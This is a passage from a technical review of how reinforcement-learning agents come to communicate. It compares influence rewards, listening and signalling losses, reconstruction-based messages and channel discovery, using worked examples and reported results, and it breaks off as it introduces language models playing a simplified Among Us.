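Jaques and colleagues expected messages to gain influence only if they were useful, because a listener can ignore the rest. They looked for evidence in 100 combinations of hyperparameters and seeds. For each of the five agents in a run, they recorded how much the others influenced it and how much task reward it earned, then normalised both numbers within the run. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest ($p < 0.001$ in both). Squaring these correlations suggests that influence statistically accounts for about 45% of the variation in reward among agents in the same run of Cleanup, and about 12% in Harvest.

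Normalising within each run means that agents are compared only with others that trained alongside them under the same settings. Otherwise, a good learning rate might make all five agents both more responsive and more successful, which would create a correlation between runs even if messages were useless. Using many settings and seeds also makes it unlikely that the pattern is peculiar to one well-tuned group.

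But running more seeds cannot establish that following messages *caused* the higher rewards, because agents within a run differ in other ways. In Cleanup, an agent earns no apples while it is in the river, and may keep cleaning regardless of the messages it receives. An agent in the field earns apples and changes direction often, which gives messages more opportunities to affect it. This difference in roles could produce a correlation between following messages and reward even if the messages helped nobody. A difference in skill could do the same, since an agent that has learned to use all its inputs will probably respond more to messages and also find more apples.

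The correlation is stronger in Cleanup, where the roles differ more. That fits the explanation based on roles, but messages could also be more valuable there, since an agent in the river cannot see whether apples have grown. Replacing the messages to one trained agent, as Eccles and colleagues did in Treasure Hunt, would help decide between these explanations. If that agent then collected fewer apples while the others' policies stayed fixed, the original messages must have been helping it.

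## Why paying for influence may not start communication

A sender can earn an influence reward only if its message changes what the listener does, but in the babbling equilibrium the listener ignores every message. Two other objections are that the reward gives the listener no reason to attend to messages, and that a sender can earn it with messages unrelated to what it sees. Eccles and colleagues added the reward to tasks where agents often failed to communicate and found no significant benefit. Jaques and colleagues did see clear gains in Cleanup and Harvest, but most of the possible reasons for the difference are untested.

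### The reward disappears near babbling

When a listener ignores messages, every message earns an influence reward of zero, and a larger weight on influence does not help.

Two networks with random initial weights will rarely start at exactly that point, so it matters how the reward behaves close to it. Write the listener's probabilities as

$$\pi_L(a \mid m) = \pi_0(a) + \varepsilon\, d_m(a),$$

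where $\pi_0$ is its behaviour when it ignores messages, $d_m$ is the direction in which message $m$ shifts that behaviour, and $\varepsilon$ is its sensitivity to messages. Let $\bar d$ be the average shift over all messages. Expanding the KL divergence for small $\varepsilon$ gives

$$I(m) \approx \varepsilon \sum_a \big(d_m(a) - \bar d(a)\big) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \sum_a \frac{\big(d_m(a) - \bar d(a)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

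The first sum is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1 and any increase for one action must come from the others. Only the term with $\varepsilon^2$ remains. For the task reward, the difference between sending $m$ and sending $m'$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(s,m) - Q(s,m') = \varepsilon \sum_a \big(d_m(a) - d_{m'}(a)\big)\, r(s,a),$$

which shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If the listener becomes ten times less sensitive, the task signal falls to a tenth and the influence reward to a hundredth.

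In the two-state game, the sensitivity is the listener's separation $y$. Suppose the listener's guesses average 50–50, and the sender sends X 90% of the time in both states. The listener usually receives X, so its behaviour after X is close to its average behaviour. Sending Y therefore has more influence, about $1.62y^2$ compared with $0.02y^2$ for X.

| Listener's separation $y$ | Task reward gained by sending X instead of Y in state 1 | Influence reward gained by sending Y instead of X |
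|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00016 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0000016 |

At $y = 0.01$, the task signal is 125 times larger than the influence signal. Even with the influence weight of 4.825 that worked best in Harvest, it is 26 times larger. A weight that makes the two signals equal at one sensitivity is ten times too small when the sensitivity is ten times lower. If the sender uses X and Y equally often, both produce the same influence reward, so the sender learns nothing from that reward at any weight.

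A measure based on absolute differences between probabilities would shrink only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but it would still be zero for a listener that ignores every message.

The influence reward does have an advantage over the task reward here, since the program calculates it from the listener's probabilities and so avoids the noise of lucky and unlucky guesses. Suppose that a message head learns from influence alone, as in the best Cleanup setting, and that the training method scales up small gradients, as RMSProp does. The sender could then learn which message moves the listener more, even if the effect is tiny. But this would not teach it to send different messages in different states, which a code requires.

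### The listener learns only from the task

In their messaging experiment, Jaques and colleagues train the listener's action head on the task reward alone. They see this as a safeguard against influence that does not help the listener. Influence through visible actions lacks this safeguard. For example, one agent can change another's behaviour by blocking its path, without helping it.

The same safeguard means that the influence reward cannot get a listener to start listening. In the two-state game, the listener's separation grows at the rate $x/8$ near babbling, whether or not the sender earns anything for influence. The reward could help indirectly by increasing $x$, the sender's separation of the two states. To see whether it does, let $\Delta = I(X) - I(Y)$ and let $\beta$ be the weight on influence. Near 50–50, the sender's separation changes at the rate

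$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{y}{8} + \frac{\beta\Delta}{2}\Big[p_1^2(1-p_1)^2 - p_2^2(1-p_2)^2\Big].$$

The influence reward raises or lowers $p_1$ and $p_2$ together, because $\Delta$ is the same in both states. Its effects on the difference between them cancel when $p_1 = p_2$, and nearly cancel when the two are close. $\Delta$ also shrinks at least as fast as $y^2$, so the second term is negligible beside the first for a pair close enough to babbling. A weak code therefore grows at a rate of 1/8 with or without the influence reward. If an entropy bonus has made babbling stable, adding an influence reward leaves it stable.

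One remedy would be to reward the listener as well. Jaques and colleagues report that this sometimes helped in their experiment with visible actions, but they did not use it for messages because it would have prevented the agents from training independently.

### Messages that ignore the state

What would a sender do if it cared only about influence? Take the listener from the earlier example, which goes left with probability 0.9 after X and 0.3 after Y. Suppose that left is correct in state 1 and right is correct in state 2, that the states are equally likely, and that a correct move earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. The answer depends on how the program weights the counterfactual messages:

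| Sender | Task reward | Influence, equal weights | Influence, weights from overall message use | Influence, weights from the policy in the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0 | 0.226 | 0 | 0 |
| X with probability 0.53 in both states | 0 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.206 |
| X in state 1, Y in state 2 | +0.6 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0 |
| Y in state 1, X in state 2 | −0.6 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0 |

With equal weights, the sender's best policy is to send X, the message that moves the listener furthest from its average behaviour, every time. This conveys no information about the state, yet it earns more than a perfect code. The listener may never correct the problem, because if it never receives Y, it isn't trained to respond to Y. The sender can then keep earning a reward for a difference that never appears in the listener's behaviour.

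Weighting the counterfactuals by how often the sender uses each message removes the reward for repeating one message, but random messages sent in the best proportion still get slightly more reward than the perfect code. If the weights come from the sender's policy in the current state, random messages still get a reward of 0.206 while the perfect code gets none, so the reward discourages the sender from using the code.

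In all three cases, the code that causes the most listener errors gets as large an influence reward as the code that makes the listener right. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the same general criticism, that the reward does not depend on whether influence benefits either agent. It instead proposes rewarding an agent for control over future states, its own or another agent's. A designer can then choose whom the agent should help, which the influence reward does not allow.

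The task reward can correct these faults once the listener responds. In state 2, sending Y to this listener earns 1.2 more task reward than sending X, while X earns only 0.042 more influence reward. The sender will therefore use Y unless influence is weighted more than about 28 times as heavily as the task reward. But a sender that shares the task reward could have learned the code from that reward alone. In such a game, the influence reward is too weak to help near babbling and mostly unnecessary once the listener responds.

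An influence reward might still help a sender that has almost stopped using one of its messages. If the reward's weights are based on how often the sender uses each message overall, the rare message earns a higher reward, which keeps both messages available for a code. An entropy bonus would also do this, but it would pull the sender towards choosing messages at random in each state. The influence reward avoids this if its weights do not depend on the current state.

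### The test on digits and treasure

Eccles and colleagues tried the influence reward on the digit task. None of the 50 runs ended with an average reward above 0.2, the same as without it. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate again reaches 7%, so the influence reward might help occasionally, but it did not reliably start communication. These networks were able to learn the task, since most runs succeeded when they trained the listener or the sender directly.

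They report that the sender seemed unable to gain any influence over the listener. They also argue that the reward should not help in this task, because the policy that most influences a fixed listener does not depend on the digit the sender sees. The reward gives the sender no incentive to use different messages for different digits, so the listener has no more to learn from than before.

These are two different problems. A sender that gains no influence gets no reward to learn from, as in the calculation near babbling. A sender that gains influence with uninformative messages is rewarded for the wrong behaviour. Measuring CIC throughout training would show which problem came first. If CIC stayed near zero, the reward never took effect. If it rose while the messages remained unrelated to the digits, the sender had learned to influence the listener without informing it. The remark that the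 sender could not gain influence suggests the first problem, but the explanation after it describes the second.

In Treasure Hunt, the listener's network calculated how much each message had influenced it, and the sender received a reward for that influence. Eccles and colleagues saw no significant improvement in task reward, but they give no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the digit result. Agents without help averaged 12.45 treasures per episode (±0.48). If there were as many runs with the influence reward, and their results varied as much, an improvement of less than about 0.7 treasures would not have been significant.

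Even so, the Treasure Hunt result tests something the digit task could not: whether an influence reward helps once some listeners respond to messages. Without any help, 28% of pairs learned to communicate, so at least some listeners came to respond, and in those pairs the reward had some influence to strengthen. It made no clear difference, which fits the argument that the task reward is already enough for a sender once its partner responds.

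### Why Cleanup and Harvest might be different

Agents that Jaques and colleagues rewarded for influence did better than controls with the same message channel, so rewarding influence may still help in some settings despite these objections.

The listeners in Cleanup, Harvest, the digit task and Treasure Hunt all began as random networks with messages among their inputs, so they probably all responded to messages at least slightly from the start. This initial sensitivity can explain the different results only if it was higher in Cleanup and Harvest, or if it helped learning more in those games.

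Having more listeners may have helped. Each sender's influence reward was the sum of its effects on four listeners, so one responsive listener was enough to produce a reward. A sender in the digit task depended on a single listener. This explanation is untested. Researchers could check it by measuring CIC before training in both sets of tasks, then varying the number of listeners.

A second possibility is that the messages were already informative. The action and message heads in Jaques and colleagues' network shared earlier layers, and Lowe and colleagues found that such sharing can make even an untrained message head reveal the sender's next action. In the two-state game, this would correspond to $x$ being above zero without any reward for signalling. Listeners could learn from those messages, and the influence reward could strengthen a connection that already existed.

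This would answer the objection that the reward does not make messages depend on the state, because the shared layers would create that dependence. It also fits the failure on the digit task. The sender there has nothing to learn except which message to send, so nothing trains its layers to recognise digits until the listener responds.

Treasure Hunt is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because its agents also had shared layers. A relevant difference may be that every sender in Cleanup also collects apples, so it learns to recognise them from its own task reward. In Treasure Hunt, the agent that can see the treasure can never collect it, so it has little reason to learn where the treasure is until its partner uses its messages. Sharing layers may therefore help only when the sender needs the same information for its own actions.

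No experiment has tested this on the Cleanup or Harvest results. The natural test is to repeat the training with separate networks for messages and actions, as Lowe and colleagues did in their matrix games. If the influence reward no longer helped, shared layers would probably explain the original benefit.

The shared layers may also have let the agents score higher without communicating better. Lowe and colleagues warn that when one training method earns more reward than another, it may simply have produced better action policies. Training the message head on influence changes the shared layers, and those changes might help an agent act well even if no other agent used its messages. The best settings gave the message head's training a weight of only about 0.07, which would limit this effect but not remove it. Scrambling the messages throughout training would separate this effect from the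 benefit of communication, because the agents would still receive the influence reward but could not use the messages' content. The program would have to compute that reward as if it had delivered the original messages.

The tasks also differ in how they reward agents. In the digit task and Treasure Hunt, both agents receive the same reward, so a sender benefits whenever its message helps the listener. In Cleanup and Harvest, each agent earns reward only for the apples it collects itself, so a sender that tells another agent where the apples are may gain nothing, or even lose apples to that agent. An influence reward gives the sender a reason to send messages that others will act on.

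This explanation seems the most promising because it identifies something the influence reward provides that the task reward lacks. It would also explain why the best setting in Cleanup gave the message head no task reward. If the apples a sender collects are weak evidence of whether its messages help others, then removing them from the message head's reward may remove mostly noise. But the explanation covers only the sender's incentive to influence a listener, and the listener must still find some messages worth following.

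This explanation is also untested, though a small change to Treasure Hunt would test it. If only the agent that collects the treasure received the reward, the other agent would have no reason to report what it saw, and an influence reward might help more than it did in the original version. If the influence reward still made no difference, the separate rewards in Cleanup and Harvest would be a less likely explanation.

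The tasks also differ in how soon a partial code helps. An agent cleaning the river in Cleanup can use a single hint that apples have grown, because it already knows how to walk to the field and collect them. In the digit task, a hint is useless until the listener can also read its own digit. Again, nobody has tested the influence reward in versions of one task that differ only in this respect.

### Chosen settings and few seeds

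The choice of hyperparameters may account for some of the benefit. Jaques and colleagues ran their best settings with five seeds each, whereas Eccles and colleagues ran each digit condition 50 times. When each run either succeeds or fails, a setting can easily look good by chance in only five runs. If 28% of runs succeed on average, at least three out of five will succeed about 14% of the time. If twenty settings all have that same success rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them will succeed in three or more of its five runs.

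The search also produced quite different settings for the two groups. In Cleanup, the entropy bonus on the influence agents' actions was 0.00305, about 12 times the controls' 0.000249. In Harvest it was about 13 times as large. A larger bonus makes listeners experiment more with how they respond to messages, which can itself help a code get started. The reported gains therefore come from the influence reward together with settings chosen to suit it.

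Comparing final scores at different settings is fair, since each method should have a chance to perform at its best, and the controls' search could also have selected a high entropy bonus if that had helped them. But the different settings make it harder to identify what caused the improvement. Running each group at the other's best settings would show how much of the improvement depends on the reward.

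The benefit held across each method's five best settings, so a lucky choice of settings is unlikely to explain all of it. But all five were the top results of the same search. A stronger test would fix the settings in advance and train agents with many new random seeds.

### Later attempts in the same games

In the master's thesis *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk combined curiosity with empowerment and tested several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest. The agents learned with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change a policy. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic motivation made a significant difference.

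This is only a loose replication. It uses the same games but a different learning algorithm, and it adds curiosity, so it tests more than influence. Heemskerk did not tune the hyperparameters, while Jaques and colleagues searched for good ones. In Harvest, PPO failed to learn the game, so the comparison there is weak evidence of what an influence reward could add to agents that do learn. Still, the thesis suggests that someone who adds intrinsic motivation to a standard algorithm should not expect an improvement without tuning.

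Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023), in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, came closer to the original experiments. They trained groups of five agents with PPO in both games and tuned the hyperparameters for each method. Each influence agent used a model of the others to estimate how its visible actions affected them, as in the third experiment of Jaques and colleagues.

In Cleanup, the influence agents did slightly better than agents with task reward alone, and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward for seeking situations they could not yet predict. This suggests that the improvement may come from better exploration in general rather than from influence specifically. In Harvest, the influence agents scored about the same as most other groups.

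However, Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most one million steps, compared with 500 million in the original version of this experiment. Jaques and colleagues increased the weight on influence over tens of millions of steps or more, so the later study ended before the original agents would have received most of their influence reward. The later study is fair evidence that rewarding influence brings little benefit early in training, but it cannot show whether the larger gains would appear later. It also had no message channel, so it does not test whether the reward can start communication.

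*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) uses published learning curves to compare influence agents, which scored about 200 in Cleanup after 300 million steps, with inequity-averse agents, which scored about 250 after 160 million. Those influence agents influenced others through visible actions, and the comparison involved no new runs with the influence reward. It therefore helps rank the methods but doesn't make the original result more certain.

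The reward in *PIMAEX* combines curiosity and influence, so a gain from it would not show what influence contributes on its own. A direct test of whether rewarding influence can start communication would need control agents with the same message channel but no influence reward. It would also need to measure whether messages depended on what the sender saw, and whether replacing them made listeners do worse.

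## Training the listener or the sender directly

The influence reward goes to the sender, which has no direct control over how the listener responds. Eccles and colleagues instead built nearly the same quantity into the listener's training and added a counterpart for the sender. Both are auxiliary losses, extra terms that the agents are trained to minimize while they also learn to earn reward. The losses are meant to get one agent using the channel before the other does, so that the other has something to learn from.

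### Making the listener react

The listener's loss starts from the same comparison as their multi-step CIC. The program runs the listener's network on its full history $h_t$ and on the history without messages, $h'_t$, which gives the action probabilities $\pi_L(a \mid h_t)$ and $\bar\pi_L(a \mid h'_t)$. One loss trains the message-free output to predict the full one:

$$L_{\text{predict}} = -\sum_a \pi_L(a \mid h_t)\,\log \bar\pi_L(a \mid h'_t).$$

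This is smallest on average when the message-free output equals the listener's average behaviour over the messages it might have received. The positive-listening loss then rewards the distance between the two:

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\sum_a \big|\pi_L(a \mid h_t) - \bar\pi_L(a \mid h'_t)\big|.$$

Each loss sends gradients through only one of the two outputs. Otherwise the network could increase the distance by making its message-free prediction worse. If X and Y are equally common, the listener that goes left with probability 0.9 after X and 0.3 after Y has an average probability of 0.6, and the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 after either message.

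Eccles and colleagues used absolute differences instead of KL divergence because training was more stable. The two-state game suggests a further advantage. If the sender uses X and Y equally often, the average distance is exactly $|y|$, the size of the listener's separation, and its slope is 1 however small $y$ is. A KL divergence would shrink with $y^2$, so its slope would vanish near babbling. With a weight of $w$ on the listening loss, the equations near 50–50 become

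$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{y}{8}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x + w\,\mathrm{sign}(y)}{8}.$$

The listener's random initial weights give it a slight preference for one code. The loss strengthens that preference at a steady rate, and the sender adapts to it. With $w = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, a pair that starts at $x = y = 0.001$ reaches $x = 0.1$ after about 105 rounds, compared with about 370 without the loss.

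The influence reward goes to the sender, which cannot directly change how the listener's network responds to messages. Training the listener changes that response directly. It also requires no access to the sender, so the agents can still train independently.

The loss covers all past messages. Eccles and colleagues also tried a version that removes only the latest message from the comparison, but it brought no improvement, probably because senders in Treasure Hunt often repeat the same symbol. If the listener has already received a symbol twenty times, hiding the twenty-first should hardly change what it does.

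### Making the sender informative

The sender's loss starts from the mutual information between its message and its history $h$:

$$I(m; h) = H(\bar\pi_S) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_S(\cdot \mid h))\big].$$

Here $\bar\pi_S$ is the sender's average message distribution over a batch of experience. The quantity is largest when the sender uses all its messages equally often and always sends the same message after a given history.

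Directly maximising this quantity worked badly in training, and Eccles and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the gradient of the entropy becomes infinite as a policy approaches certainty. Second, a sender that is already nearly certain has to become less certain before it can improve its code. To change its preferred message in some situation, it has to pass through a point where no message has more than half the probability, and the entropy there is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

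They therefore replaced the second term with a target:

$$L_{\text{signal}} = -\lambda H(\bar\pi_S) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(H(\pi_S(\cdot \mid h)) - H_{\text{target}}\big)^2\Big].$$

The sender should vary its messages overall, but its choice in each situation should be fairly predictable, though not certain. (The paper's pseudocode puts $\lambda$ on the squared term instead of the first one, which matters to anyone who copies the paper's $\lambda$ of 3.) The targets were 1.0 for the digit task, with 20 messages, and 0.8 for Treasure Hunt, with five. Both are a little above 0.69, which fits the second explanation. But Eccles and colleagues report that results were not very sensitive to the target, and the values they tried in Treasure Hunt included 0.4, so the infinite gradients may have been the bigger problem.

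A sender can keep some randomness in its messages without making them ambiguous. With 20 messages for ten digits, it can give each digit two messages of its own and choose between them by coin toss. That alone provides an entropy of 0.69.

Near babbling, the signalling loss pushes the sender's separation $x$ away from zero with a strength proportional to $x$, as long as the messages are more random than the target. This is the opposite of an entropy bonus's effect. The loss can therefore increase $x$ even when $y$ is zero and the listener ignores every message, which neither the task reward nor the influence reward can do.

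### Fifty runs per setting

Eccles and colleagues tested both losses on the digit task and Treasure Hunt, using the same thresholds for a useful code as in the unaided runs:

| Losses added | Digit runs with a useful code | Average reward in those runs | Treasure Hunt runs with a useful code | Treasures per episode, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 0.92 | 64% | 13.94 |
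| Signalling | 98% | 0.99 | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 0.98 | 94% | 15.14 |

Adding either loss was enough for most pairs to solve a task that no pair had solved before. The influence reward had no such effect in the same networks, even though the search for a good weight in the digit task went up to 10.

These results are less likely than those from Cleanup and Harvest to depend on lucky hyperparameter settings. The experimenters chose hyperparameters using five runs per setting, then ran the chosen setting 50 times. When they combined the losses, they reused the settings that had worked for each loss separately, without further tuning. The digit task did favour the signalling runs in one way, because they had no entropy bonus on messages while the final unaided runs had one of 0.03. But the experimenters had tried bonuses from 0 to 0.3 when choosing settings for the unaided runs, and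 none helped.

It is less certain that signalling is the better of the two, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap in both tasks (76–94% and 90–100% for digits, 50–76% and 71–92% for Treasure Hunt). There is still good reason to expect it, since a listener can ignore useless messages without losing reward, while useless reactions can reduce its reward.

The experimenters also tracked how much each agent could gain by using the channel better, which had stayed low in the unaided runs. With the listening loss, the sender's potential gain rose first, followed by the listener's. With the signalling loss, the listener's rose first. The first rise is almost guaranteed, because each loss directly increases what the other agent could gain. The second rise is more informative, because it comes from a change in the agent that has no added loss. It shows that once one agent uses the channel, ordinary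 reward is enough to teach the other.

### Useless reactions and irrelevant facts

Neither loss depends on whether communication helps. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that most policies satisfying these losses would earn little reward, and that the problem is worse for listening. They intend the losses only to get agents to use the channel. The task reward then has to shape what the messages mean.

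A listener can react to random messages without losing reward when the two states are equally common. But suppose state 1 has a probability of 0.9, the sender chooses messages at random, and the listener always guesses "state 1". If the listener starts guessing "state 2" after Y, its average reward falls by 0.8 for each unit of separation. The listening loss offsets only $w$ per unit, so it can get the listener to start responding only if $w$ is above 0.8. The digit task used a weight of 0.01. If the listener has a good default action, the sender may therefore need a signalling loss instead.

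The signalling loss can reward unhelpful messages when one state dominates. A sender that names the state would use one message 90% of the time, but the loss favours using both messages equally. If the sender sees a handwritten digit, it could balance its messages by splitting the common digit by a visible detail such as slant. This wouldn't help the listener, but the loss scores a message about slant as highly as one about the digit.

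*Emergent Communication with World Models* argues that listening losses encourage a sender to issue commands. People seldom change their immediate behaviour because of the information they take in each day, but a listening loss rewards a listener for acting differently after every message. In Treasure Hunt, a listener still crossing the map may have the same best move whatever it has heard, and the loss slightly penalises it for making that move. In the digit task, however, the loss barely conflicts with the best policy. A listener that uses a perfect code names one sum with certainty, while its prediction without a message is spread over ten sums. The distance between these predictions is 1.8, close to the maximum of 1.89.

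Many successful runs still stopped at a partial code. In the median-reward Treasure Hunt run with both losses, the sender reported only on the rightmost tunnel. When it sent one particular symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. The best run used several symbols, including two for the right-hand tunnels and one for the left. Successful runs with both losses averaged 15.41 treasures per episode, compared with 14.67 for successful runs without the losses, so the losses seem to improve the codes a little. But they do not solve the joint exploration problem that remains once a partial code works.

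### Messages that rebuild what the sender sees

A more drastic remedy is to stop using reinforcement learning to train the sender's messages. *Emergent Communication with World Models* includes an early version, in which a second network reconstructs the sender's observation from its message and the reconstruction error trains the sender. In a simple game where the listener guesses which of two paths holds a flag, the baseline models did not develop a useful code without this training signal.

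Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, made reconstruction the whole of the sender's training. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input and one that restores it. Here an image network first turns the sender's view into 128 numbers, $\phi(o)$. The encoder compresses these into a short string of discrete symbols, which is the message, and the decoder tries to recover them as $\hat\phi(o)$. The loss is the squared error,

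$$L_{\text{rebuild}} = \big\|\phi(o) - \hat\phi(o)\big\|^2.$$

The listener receives only the symbols and learns from the task reward what to do with them.

In the two-state game, this amounts to fixing the sender's separation at $x = 1$ from the start, which makes the listener's gradient as strong as possible. With a learning rate of 0.1, a listener that follows the average gradient raises its separation from 0.01 to 0.5 in about 48 rounds, compared with about 340 when both agents start out babbling and have to learn together. Joint exploration is not a problem here because only the listener has to learn.

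Lin and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, two agents each see a photograph from one of ten categories and must name the category of the other's photograph. In the second, two agents earn a reward only if they open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal and finish sooner if the first to see it tells the others. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

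| Messages | Photographs (reward) | Doors (reward) | Search (steps, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Learned from reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Learned from reward, with listening and signalling losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Autoencoder | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

The losses from Eccles and colleagues made a large difference in the task with doors but very little in the one with photographs. Lin and colleagues say these losses need a lot of tuning for each task, and they may not have found the best settings. Still, the autoencoder had a wide lead in all three tasks and needed almost no changes between them.

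Surprisingly, performance dropped in two tasks and stayed about the same in the search task when Lin and colleagues trained a message policy by reinforcement learning on top of the autoencoder's output. They suggest that adding reward back reintroduces joint exploration and its noise.

The reconstruction error still does not distinguish features the listener needs from features it does not. If the message is too short to describe the whole view, the sender may describe the background instead of what the listener needs. This may partly explain why the photograph score, though the best of the four, is only about a third of the maximum, since photographs contain much more detail than a category name. The method also assumes that the useful information is in the sender's current view.

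Each agent also learns its own code, so a listener with several partners may have to learn several codes. Lo, Foerster and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning*, address this with a loss that compares messages with one another instead of reconstructing the view. It makes messages similar if agents sent them within five steps of each other in the same episode, and dissimilar if they come from different episodes. To check for a common code, they gave different agents the same observations and measured how similar their messages were, with 1 meaning that the messages pointed in the same direction. In the search task, agents trained with this loss scored 0.92, compared with 0.85 for autoencoders and 0.49 for agents with the positive-listening loss.

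The common code also carried more useful information. A small classifier was 91% accurate at identifying from a message which of five regions held the goal, compared with 76% for autoencoder messages. The contrastive agents did best in all three tasks, although the margin was small in the traffic junction task, where agents did well without communicating. Here too, adding gradients from the task reward, this time passed between agents as in DIAL, did not improve performance and usually reduced it.

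### Senders that gain nothing and listeners that never try

Reconstruction trains the sender's messages without using its reward, so it should not matter whether the sender has anything to gain. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025) tested this directly in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method generalises that of Lin and colleagues. Each agent reconstructs its own observation from all the agents' messages together, and a KL term keeps its message distribution close to a fixed reference.

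One of their games is close to the two-state game. One agent sees whether the correct answer is left or right, the other sees nothing, and each is rewarded only for its own answer. The informed agent answers correctly without help, so the reward gives it no reason to send anything useful. If the other agent guesses, the pair earns 1.45 on average. Agents that learned messages from reward did no better than agents without a channel, while agents trained by reconstruction came close to the maximum of 2.

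In a second game, a stationary agent saw which of 16 cells held a reward but never received any reward itself, and its partner had to find the cell. Reconstruction helped significantly there too. Replacing the trained messages with random ones significantly reduced performance in both games, which is good evidence that listeners were using the content. However, both games were easy tests of the method. There were 20 possible messages for 16 locations in one and five for two answers in the other, so the sender could report everything it saw and never had to choose what mattered.

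A sender that reports only its current view can't help when that view is blocked. In *Dreamer-CPC*, Takayama, Yoshida and Taniguchi (2026) generate messages from a world model, a network that keeps a running summary of past observations and predicts what comes next. In a task where observations of an apple temporarily go missing, their agents earned 4 to 5 times as much reward as agents using the earlier method. The messages contributed to this gain, since the new agents also outperformed agents that had the same kind of world model but no communication channel. Some of the gain may also come from the world model, which helps each agent choose its actions.

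Other recent work varies where the messages' content comes from. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) combines contrastive and predictive losses with a set of learned prototypes, so that events such as a blocked warehouse aisle map to stable, reusable messages. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents that use autoencoder messages with agents that learn a predefined language.

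In *Latent Telepathy*, Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) provide an unusually clear test of how much of the problem remains once the messages are good. In a simulated building, a scout could see which of two corridors was blocked, and a navigator that could not see this had to choose one. Before any task training, they trained a vision network to predict the features of the next camera frame, froze it, and gave both robots the same copy. The scout broadcast the network's output, and the navigator learned how to use it from reward alone. The navigator chose the clear corridor in 99.7% of episodes, compared with 49.6% without messages.

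The layer that reads the messages started with its output weights at zero, so the navigator initially ignored every message, as in babbling. It still learned to use them, as the two-state game predicts for a listener whose partner already sends informative messages.

Yet the first six attempts with continuous steering failed. Wang and colleagues then replaced the scout's message with a single bit that directly identified the blocked corridor, but the navigator still chose correctly only 44% and 53% of the time in two runs. It had settled on one corridor. Reaching the other required steering the same way for about 30 consecutive steps, while the navigator explored through independent random nudges at each step. They estimated the chance of these nudges producing such a detour at around $10^{-14}$. In 128 test episodes with close to the trained amount of noise, the navigator never entered the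 other corridor.

A message about a choice that the listener never makes cannot affect its reward, so the navigator could not learn from even a perfect sender. More noise did not help because it ruined the steering before it produced enough detours. The navigator did learn when it picked a route once per episode and left the steering to a separate controller, since it then tried both corridors regularly during training. Training the sender directly can remove the need for the sender and listener to explore together, but the listener still has to explore its own actions.

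### Finding a place where messages arrive

All these methods assume that every message sent reaches the listener. Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their phone booth maze, the sender knows which of two exits is correct, and the listener is in another room. A hint reaches the listener only if both agents are in working booths. The right exit earns 1 and the wrong one −0.5, so guessing earns 0.25 on average. The agents have to find the booths before they can develop a code, and nothing in the task reward guides them there.

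The remedy is to add a reward for locations where the sender's actions can change what the listener *observes*:

$$R' = R + \beta\, I(A_S; O_L).$$

$A_S$ is the sender's action, which may be a message, and $O_L$ is the listener's next observation. Unlike the influence reward, this reward is positive as soon as a hint can reach the listener, even if the listener ignores it.

The reward draws the sender to a booth but is the same for every action there, so it does not encourage the sender to use the booth. A second term in the training loss makes the sender's policy favour hints over moves. During this stage, the agents also use a learning method that stops them from attaching meanings to hints, so that they don't commit to a code too early. Training then switches to DIAL, and the agents learn what the hints mean.

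With this method, the sender learned to reach the booth in the fewest possible steps. None of the other methods, including one with the influence reward, found the booth within an episode, and their final rewards stayed at 0.25, the reward for guessing. The full method earned significantly more. When either the discovery reward or DIAL was removed, the agents went back to guessing, so both were necessary.

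The discovery reward also measures the quality of a channel. If a booth drops half the messages and the listener can tell when nothing has arrived, two equally likely hints convey 0.5 bits instead of 1. With this reward, the sender in a maze with several booths learned to walk past a noisy booth to reach a reliable one further away. A fixed bonus for visiting any working booth led it to the noisy one because that was closer.

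The results come from four seeds in purpose-built mazes. The method also needs a simulator to calculate the reward, by checking what the listener would observe after each possible action, and the researchers chose when to switch stages by trial and error. The reward does not give the hints meaning, which came from DIAL in these experiments. Listening and signalling losses might replace DIAL for agents that cannot share gradients, but the experiments did not test this.

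## Rewarding messages that move the listener toward the truth

A sender can receive as much influence reward for misleading a listener as for informing it. One fix is to reward only influence that brings the listener closer to the right answer. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using language models that play a version of the video game Among Us.

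### Finding the imposter

Most players in Among Us are crewmates, who try to complete tasks while a hidden imposter tries to kill them. In the simplified version, four crewmates and one imposter move between rooms on a small grid. Players see only what happens in their own room, and crewmates see nothing while they work on a task. When a player reports a body, everyone gathers to talk. Each living player sends two messages of at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text), and then they all vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting the imposter, and they lose once only one of them is left.

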